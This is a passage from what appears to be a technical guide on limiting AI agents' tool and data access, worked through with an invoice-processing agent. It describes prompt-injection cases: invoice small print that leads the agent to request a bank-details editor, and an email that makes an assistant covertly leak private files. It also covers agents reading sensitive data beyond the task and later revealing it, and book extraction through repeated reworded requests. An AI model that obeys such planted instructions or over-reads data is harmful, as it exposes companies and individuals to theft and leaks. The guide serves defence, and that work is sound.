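Suppose the supplier lookup fails in 300 such runs, each with a different invoice, and the agent never calls the bank-details editor. The upper bound on the chance of a call is then 1% per failure. If the lookup fails in about 50 real sessions a year, the company should expect at most half a call a year from those failures on average. The 90-day log alone gives an upper bound of 12 calls a year from all causes. If the agent instead calls the editor in 30 of the 300 runs, the company should expect about five calls a year, and the lookup probably didn't fail during the quarter when the editor went unused. Testing one kind of failure this way in all 14 used tools would take 4,200 runs.

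Software for such tests already exists. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools, records each call, and changes the replies to imitate faults. The five agents it tested handled 92% of cases where a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those where the tool returned bad data. A stress test that used only error messages would therefore miss the faults that agents handle worst. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a similar program that can also delay replies or return them in the wrong format.

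The log has to record which failures were deliberate. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each affected step. Without such marks, a reviewer might count the bank-details editor as used, and keep it, because a test had caused the agent to call it.

The company can replay invoices that contain hidden instructions in the same way, but the rule of three then gives a bound only for attacks like those in the test. An attacker who has found a more effective attack can send it in every invoice, so the company can't multiply that bound by the number of sessions per year, as it could for failures of the supplier lookup.

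## Data a system can read but has not read

A reviewer can consider the invoice agent's 40 tools one at a time, but not the millions of records it may be able to read. Auditors can still read logs, list what the agent can reach and remove access to see what breaks. The results are harder to interpret for data than for tools, because the two kinds of access differ in several ways.

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) warns developers against Sites.Read.All, a permission that lets a program read every site in a company's SharePoint, a system for storing and sharing files. Once the program opens one file, reviewers checking the logs can count the whole permission as used.

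An agent may also inherit all of a person's access. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files and messages, can read only what the person asking has permission to see, so its reach varies by user. Oso found that workers touch only 9% of the sensitive data they can reach. An assistant can find in seconds a badly protected file that an employee might never come across.

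Many assistants search an *index*, a copy of the text organised for fast lookup, instead of the original files, and its permissions can differ from those of the source. In the system that Microsoft's engineers describe, a person who loses access to a file may still get its contents from the index until the next update. In a 2025 forum post, *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, a user reported that an agent kept answering from a site after the user had blocked access to it. A Microsoft support worker replied that changes can take 24 to 48 hours to reach the index.

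*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that some indexes ignore the caller's permissions, so an agent can read code that its operator can't open. An auditor can check for this by sending the same query from two accounts that should get different results. If the results are identical, the index bypasses the permissions. Permission filters can also have bugs. In a simulation in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked data when the application did the filtering, and none did when the database filtered each row. The 0.2% reflects the simulated bugs, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems leak.

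An agent leaves most records unread in any given period, even when it should have access to them. For example, an accounts agent needs access to every supplier's contract because nobody knows which supplier's invoice will be disputed next.

### From readable to influential

Suppose the invoice agent can search a shared folder of 10,000 files. Of these, 9,940 are suppliers' contracts and price lists, and 60 are payroll spreadsheets that someone saved there by mistake. Over 90 days, an auditor finds the following:

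| State | Meaning | All files | Payroll files | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | The agent's permissions let it open the file | 10,000 | 60 | Permissions report |
| Retrieved | A search or file tool fetched the file | 900 | 5 | Search and file-access logs |
| In context | Some of the text entered the model's input | 300 | 1 | Full record of tool results |
| Influential | The text changed what the agent wrote or did | About 120 | 0 | Repeated runs |

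The agent's search software fetches the 20 files that most closely match each query but passes only the best few to the model, and many of the fetched files never enter the model's context. One payroll spreadsheet did enter it, because it lists a freelancer who also invoices the company.

A log that records only successful searches would not show whether the permission check worked. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing companies' AI systems, would have each log entry record the query, the identity of the user or agent, whether access was allowed or refused and why, and the identifier and version of each source. The version matters because someone may have edited the file since the search.

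According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit log lists the files and messages that Copilot accessed for a response, along with the type of access, any sensitivity label and whether the attempt succeeded. The fields Microsoft describes identify the file but not the passage the model received, and they identify the user's prompt and Copilot's reply only by number. For more detail, Microsoft directs customers to eDiscovery, its software for searching stored records.

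The auditor needs the text that the tools returned to find out what entered the model's context. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) searches that text for lines that occur in only one file. It counts a file as "touched" if one such line appears, but counts a chosen passage as "read" only if every line of it appears. An agent that saw the first line of a contract has touched the file, but may not have seen the payment terms on line 20.

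Logs don't record whether a file influenced the agent's output, so the auditor has to test for it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of why models add citations, ran each question twice with the same prompt, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of similar structure. An auditor could replace a contract in the same way and see whether the agent still approves the invoice. As with removing tools, the test needs repeated runs, and it can miss a file's influence if another file contains the same fact.

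A simpler method is to check which sentences of an answer the retrieved text supports, as *CiteEval* (2025) does. But this doesn't prove that the text influenced the answer, since the model might have stated the same facts without it.

Data can leak later even if it had no influence on the task. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on ten models 1,182 invented tasks that they could complete without reading the sensitive data nearby. The agents read some of it anyway in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In one task, an agent needed two blood-test results from a patient's record. If the agent named those two fields, the tool returned only them, but if it requested every field, the tool also returned the patient's national identity number and home address.

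After each task, the researchers asked a follow-up question about the sensitive information. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed a sensitive fact in 88% of the cases where it had read more than it needed, and GPT-5.1 did so in 79% of such cases. The models also revealed such facts in an average of 13% of all cases without any excess reading that the researchers detected.

### The 1Password survey

Confusion between readable and retrieved data affects the best-known figures on agents and unapproved data. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that agents access unapproved data at 41% of organisations and access roughly twice as much data as they are allowed to. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* repeated the second finding, describing the data as "touched" by agents. But the original chart compares the types of data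 that agents are allowed to access with the types they *can* access, which is closer to a measure of readable data than of retrieved data.

The survey covered 1,000 employees at US companies with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security and half in software development. Their answers are estimates that nobody checked against permissions or logs. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than "a best guess" about what agents are accessing, and 71% of respondents said they lacked a full view of which agents use credentials. The doubling refers to types of data, such as HR records, so it doesn't mean that agents read twice as many files as they should. 1Password sells software for controlling agents' access. The survey is reasonable evidence that many technical staff believe their agents have too much access, but weak evidence of how much excess access the agents have.

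### Finding out who can read what

An auditor can measure *effective read access*, meaning everything an account can read once all its permissions are combined. The report described in Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* counts the people who can read a SharePoint site by expanding every group into its members, adding people who have access to single files or folders, and removing duplicates. Another Microsoft report lists every site a chosen user can reach. An auditor would run that one for the agent's account, or for each person whose permissions the agent uses.

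The count of readers can be much too low, because a sharing link or a grant to "Everyone except external users" adds nobody to the count until someone uses it. A site with 30 members could show 30 readers even if it had a folder open to all 5,000 employees. The report lists the number of links and company-wide grants in separate columns. The auditor should include both in the agent's reach, since an agent might, for example, find a sharing link in an email.

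Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes a scan for content whose permissions are broader than its sensitivity warrants. Broad access alone doesn't make a file overshared. Everyone should be able to read the holiday calendar, for example. So the auditor has to combine the permissions report with a search for sensitive content, such as bank details or salaries.

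The default settings could easily miss the 60 payroll files. Microsoft says its automatic weekly assessment covers the 100 most-used SharePoint sites, but forgotten files are often on rarely used sites. A custom assessment can examine individual files on up to 10 sites, but it flags a file as potentially overshared only if the file has a link for outsiders or anonymous users, so it would not flag payroll files that any employee could open without such a link.

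A file can also stop appearing in an assistant's answers but remain readable. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing anyone's permissions. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting can take over a week to take effect. It has exempted files a user recently opened, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft is removing this exemption. Once the setting is on, the retrieval log may contain no reads through Copilot, although another agent with the same user's permissions could still open every file.

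If the agent writes to other people, their permissions matter too. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an attack in which Bob sends Alice an email with hidden instructions. Alice's assistant drafts a reply using files that only Alice may read, disguising their contents so that she doesn't notice the leak. The paper proposes letting the assistant use only files that everyone in the exchange may read. This would stop the attack, but also prevent the invoice agent from consulting the company's internal price limits when it answers a supplier.

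### Planting marker records

Auditors can also plant fake records, which security engineers call *honeytokens*, and watch for anyone who reads them. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) describes honeytokens as decoys, such as false credentials or database records, that nobody should have a legitimate reason to access. The company could add a contract with an invented supplier to the shared folder and include in the contract a phrase that appears nowhere else.

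Some older markers send a signal over the internet when someone opens the document. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that these often fail with AI services, which tend to strip out active content. A phrase in ordinary text is more likely to survive, and the auditor can search for it at each stage. If the record appears in the search log, the agent retrieved it. If the phrase appears in the tool results passed to the model, it entered the context, and if it appears in an email, it influenced the output. The indexing program opens every file, so the auditor has to ignore its reads.

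If there are only a few markers, the agent may miss them all. The agent read 300 of the 10,000 files, or 3%. If it had chosen files at random, it would have had about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of missing all of 20 markers. The company would need about 100 markers for a 95% chance of the agent reading at least one. Searches aren't random, however, so a marker works better if it resembles the files the auditor is worried about. A fake payroll spreadsheet that names a real freelancer would probably have turned up in the same search as the genuine one.

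### Text memorised in training

A model can also produce text it memorised during training, without opening a file or running a search, so access logs do not record this and file permissions do not restrict it. The model may hold such text for years without producing it.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model stores the text in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output it. Researchers usually test for memorisation by attempting extraction. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

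How much text can be recovered depends heavily on the method. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial models to continue books from their opening lines. They recovered 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Claude complied only after the researchers had tried 258 altered versions of the request, and GPT-4.1 only after 5,179. Most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model and don't claim to have extracted as much as possible, so GPT-4.1 may have memorised far more than 4%.

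Other tests can overstate memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper criticises the paper for counting matches as short as five words, pooling 100 attempts at each excerpt, and giving the model a detailed summary that could contain the book's own phrases. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine. Cooper also co-wrote the study with Ahmed, which uses a competing measure, but anyone could check the objection by running the same procedure on text the model can't have seen and counting the matches.

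A long exact match is strong evidence that the model memorised a text, but a failed attempt to extract the text is weak evidence that it didn't. The auditor needs a copy of the text for comparison, so these tests can't list everything a model has memorised. They also miss paraphrases. A model fine-tuned on the company's shared folder might reveal the substance of a salary policy without repeating a sentence of it.

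Deleting the payroll files after training wouldn't remove their contents from that model, and a filter couldn't trace an answer to the training file it came from. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document used to train it. The company could train on the 9,940 supplier files and share the model with everyone cleared to read them, or include the payroll files and restrict the model to the few people who may read both. Microsoft uses a version of this rule in a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

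### Should unread data be cut off?

Cutting off unread data, like cutting off idle tools, takes little judgement and leaves an attacker less to steal. Microsoft advises companies preparing for Copilot to remove inactive and outdated content, and in its oversharing guidance it suggests automatically deleting files that nobody has accessed for at least three years. Old files can also mislead a model. In an experiment reported in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two models given only outdated code wrote incompatible code in 15 and 13 of 17 cases. But an unread file can still be current, such as a contract in force with a supplier who rarely sends a bill.

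Whether the agent has read a particular file is also a poor guide to whether it will need that file. Suppose it read its 300 files a total of 500 times, and read 200 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate then gives a 40% chance (200 ÷ 500) that the next file it reads will be one it has never read before. The same estimate for its tools was one call in 3,000. If the company cut off the 9,700 unread files, the agent would look for a missing one about twice a day, and it would still have access to the payroll spreadsheet it had read.

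The alternative is to decide by purpose and sensitivity. Zhang, Han and colleagues count an item as within a task's scope only if the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it. They recommend that the workflow's owner and someone responsible for data or privacy set this boundary together, rather than leaving it to the agent. Under this test, the company would keep the agent's access to all the supplier files it might need for an invoice and remove its access to all 60 payroll files, including the one it had read.

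Nobody can judge millions of files one at a time, so the company would have to decide by type of file what the system may read. That requires accurate labels and software that enforces them. An instruction to the model isn't enough. In *PrivacyPeek*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read more than it needed in 48% of cases, and still did so in 36% when given a privacy instruction.

Purpose and sensitivity are better tests of whether the agent should have access to a file, but use is still helpful evidence about whole types of file. If the agent completed a full year's work without using any file of a particular type, it probably doesn't need that type. The reviewer can start with the sensitive types the agent has never used, then check the sensitive files it has read, since the log can't show whether it should have read them.

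## What to do with access found unused

A company that finds unused access can remove it, grant it only when a task requires it, or leave it in place and monitor how the agent uses it. In the invoice example, this decision covers the 26 idle tools and the three that the agent uses but could work without.

### The case for each policy

The main advantage of removing access is that nobody has to recognise an attack while it is happening. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that is missing from its context, however cleverly it reasons. But the invoice agent can bring its payment key into context by opening the settings file, so removal protects the company only if it puts the credential out of the agent's reach. However, if the company removes a tool the agent needs, a task will fail, or the agent may turn to a more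 powerful tool that does the same job.

On-demand access suits tools the agent rarely needs. If payments are misdirected four times a year, the agent needs its payment-recall tool in about four of its 12,000 yearly sessions. With permanent access, instructions hidden in any invoice could trigger a recall. If the agent has the tool only in those four sessions, an attacker has to reach one of them or trick someone into issuing the tool. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a version of this policy, in which the agent keeps a minimal role, receives extra rights for a particular workflow, and loses them automatically when the workflow ends.

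The argument for keeping unused access is that nobody can foresee every task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which makes it hard to limit them to the access they need. Suppose two suppliers merge and the next invoice arrives under a new name. An agent with an idle tool for merging supplier records could combine the two records in a minute. Without the tool, it would have to leave the invoice for a clerk, and the company might never learn that the missing tool caused the delay. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the strictest defences for coding agents remove too much functionality for anyone to adopt them.

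Monitoring helps only if someone can act in time, because logging a payment doesn't reverse it. Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, surveyed IT and security leaders about AI agents' access to company data. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that fewer than one in five organisations had detected their latest case of an AI agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening.

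A company can also mix the policies. Surapani and colleagues suggest allowing low-risk reads with narrow credentials and logging, having a server check medium-risk operations, and having a person approve each payment, deletion or other high-risk action. The invoice agent could then keep an idle tool that looks up public holidays, but would need a person's approval before changing a supplier's bank details.

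### How task-by-task granting works

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and can limit the values the agent may pass to it. The program blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task. A separate logic program compares the old and new rules. A change that only removes permissions applies at once, but one that adds permissions needs approval.

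*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that services such as Gmail already define. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan. MiniScope then calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. The user can refuse this set or allow it once, for the session, or always. The agent never holds the user's real credentials, and session permissions expire when the session ends.

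AgenTRIM, which Surapani and colleagues review, first examines a tool's code and records of its past runs to establish what the tool really does. Then, during a task, it filters the tools available at each step. The first stage matters because a rule based on a wrong description of a tool may allow more than its author intended.

Suppose the company combined Progent's rules with MiniScope's approval choices, and an employee asked the invoice agent to process invoice 4471. The session might go like this:

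1. The starting rules let the agent read the file for invoice 4471, look up purchase orders and suppliers, and enter an amount for that invoice. They allow nothing else.
2. The agent reads the invoice, which cites purchase order 882. The model proposes limiting lookups to that order and its supplier. This only removes permissions, so it applies at once.
3. The purchase order shows an approved amount of $1,900. The rules narrow again, so the agent can enter only that amount.
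4. Small print in the invoice tells the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The model falls for this and proposes adding the bank-details editor. The program asks the accounts manager, who refuses.
5. A note in the supplier's record reports that last month's payment went to the wrong account. The model proposes adding the payment-recall tool for that one payment. The manager confirms the mistake with the bank and allows the tool once.
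6. The agent recalls the payment, enters the $1,900 and finishes. The session's permissions expire.

The starting rules also keep the agent away from the payment key, because its file reader can open only the one invoice.

Steps 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart because both requests come from text that the agent read during the task. Progent can guarantee only that no permission is added without approval. Shi and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But a company can set Progent to approve every addition automatically, and the guarantee would then offer little protection.

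Other systems may ask users for confirmation more often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found confirmation rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Rathee and colleagues warn that people examine requests less carefully as they receive more of them, and rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline. A tired user who keeps choosing "always allow" gradually recreates the permanent access that MiniScope was meant to replace. Pincer, the system Rathee and colleagues built, tries to avoid this by having a second model answer most requests, based on the user's instructions and past approvals.

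Models also make mistakes when they write permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't. In Progent, the logic program compares each new set of rules with the previous one, so it wouldn't detect starting rules that were too broad.

### Measuring what a defence allows and what it breaks

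*Ajar* tests how much unnecessary access such defences leave open by presenting them with calls that the agent never made. In one AgentDojo task, a landlord's notice raises the rent by 100, and the agent has to change standing order 7 to 1,200. The test offers the defence that change along with unnecessary calls, such as checking the account balance or redirecting standing order 6 to an attacker. Across 97 tasks, it generates 10,471 such tests and calculates two scores:

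- *Leakage* is the share of unnecessary calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm. The weights run from 1 for a minor read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.
- *Sufficiency* is the share of necessary calls that the defence allows.

If the only unnecessary calls were a balance check (weight 1) and a transfer to a stranger (weight 27), a defence that blocked the check but allowed the transfer would have a leakage of 27/28, or 96%. A defence that blocked everything would have zero leakage but also zero sufficiency.

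The paper also measured how many legitimate tasks an agent completed with and without each defence. These are the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the defences' decisions:

| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
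| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Leakage under Progent and AC4A differed by less than 0.9 percentage points, which is too small to mean anything, since three identical runs of AC4A gave leakage between 9.6% and 13.6%. But the agent completed 37 percentage points more of its tasks with Progent. About two points of that gap existed without any defence, so AC4A accounts for roughly 35. A company that looked only at leakage would have had no reason to prefer either defence.

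AC4A writes its permissions once, before the agent has read anything, while Progent keeps revising its rules, but this difference probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Revising the rules mainly closed access that the tasks didn't need. Without these revisions, Progent's sufficiency barely changed (from 90% to 89%), but its leakage rose from 10% to 16%.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, comes closest of the five to keeping access and monitoring its use. The agent keeps its tools, and a classifier judges each call before it runs. Auto mode had nearly three times Progent's leakage and still lowered task completion by 3.4 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers could score Auto mode only on the calls its agent proposed.

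A company that removed every idle tool for every task would still face substantial risk, because the agent could misuse the tools that remained. The researchers also scored a hypothetical defence that allowed exactly the tools each task needed but didn't restrict how the agent used them. Its leakage was 36%, higher than that of any real defence in the table. When they also restricted the values the agent could pass to each tool, leakage fell to 0.2%.

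These tests can't show whether an agent needs spare access for unforeseen tasks. Every AgentDojo task has a known solution, and a tool outside that solution generally counts as unnecessary. In the rent task, the balance check counts as unnecessary, although a careful agent might reasonably check whether the account can cover the higher rent. AgentDojo's success criteria confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on rules that the researchers wrote.

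### When there is no single minimum

Some tasks have more than one smallest set of permissions, although least privilege seems to require that each have only one. Suppose the invoice agent must read a purchase order, and the accounting system offers two permissions that allow this. One allows reading and editing purchase orders. The other allows reading everything in the accounts, including payroll, but no editing. Neither permission contains the other. The first is safer if the company worries mainly about leaks, and the second if it worries mainly about tampering.

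Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has several minimal sets of permissions. A set is minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had several minimal sets, compared with 3.2% on Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the figures describe how the two companies divide up their permissions, not how often a working agent would meet such tasks.

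One of Xu's examples is reading basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A program can always choose between alternative permissions by applying a fixed rule. MiniScope's standard rule favours permissions that allow fewer operations, so it would probably select `bigquery`, even though that permission allows more than twice as many changes as the alternative. Microsoft's ratings, which run from 1 to 4, often don't help with this choice. For one task, Microsoft gives the top rating to two alternatives, although one allows 355 operations and the other 11.

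Xu concludes that the choice depends on which risks the company would rather take, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the invoice agent, that would be the accounts manager, who can judge whether a payroll leak or an altered purchase order would do more harm. Models make this choice less reliably. Six leading models chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was no worse than the one chosen on any of Xu's four risk measures and better on at least one.

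The software's maker can sometimes remove the dilemma by adding a narrower permission. For the manager's accounting system, this would be a permission to read only purchase orders.

### Ending access

Granting access task by task works only if the access ends with the task. Yu and colleagues point out that checking every call correctly is different from keeping access to a minimum throughout its life. An agent might make only authorised calls while still holding permissions from last month's work. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Help Net Security reports that some organisations revoke access on a schedule, some wait for an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools.

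An earlier survey by Delinea (2026), published in March, found that 59% of organisations lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for AI agents and other automated accounts. Delinea sells such alternatives, and both results are self-reported. Still, they suggest that many companies couldn't yet run the invoice session above, because they have no way to make the permissions expire when it ends.

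When a company decides to remove permanent access, it can work in stages so that a mistake is easy to reverse. It should first tell the people who depend on each tool what the logs and tests showed and when the agent will lose access. The finance team would probably recognise the tax-filing tool at this point, even though the agent hasn't used it in 90 days.

The company should then disable the remaining tools but keep the settings needed to restore them. It should hide each tool from the agent and also suspend the tool's permission in the accounting system, because the credential behind a hidden tool would still work. It shouldn't leave a tool visible but broken, since agents often respond to a failed tool by trying a more powerful one.

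The third stage is to wait through a full business cycle before deleting anything. For the invoice agent, that is at least a year, to cover the tax return and the annual accounts. The wait adds little risk, because an attacker can't use a suspended permission unless someone restores it. If a task fails in the tenth month because it needs a suspended tool, the company can restore the tool in minutes.

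After the wait, the company can delete the tool, its permission and its credential, then try the old credential to confirm it no longer works. It should also end any sessions still running. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke a credential immediately but take longer to stop the agent's session, which may let the agent keep working.

Before disabling anything, the company should write down how to restore access in an emergency. For the payment-recall tool, it should record who can approve restoring access outside office hours, how they do it, and when the restored access expires. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. It also advises companies to rehearse disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and undoing its mistakes.

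The company shouldn't wait a year to replace the payment key, because nobody meant the agent to have it. Anyone who has already copied the key could still use it after the company deletes it from the settings file. The company should find out which systems legitimately use the key, give them a new one, and have the bank cancel the old one.
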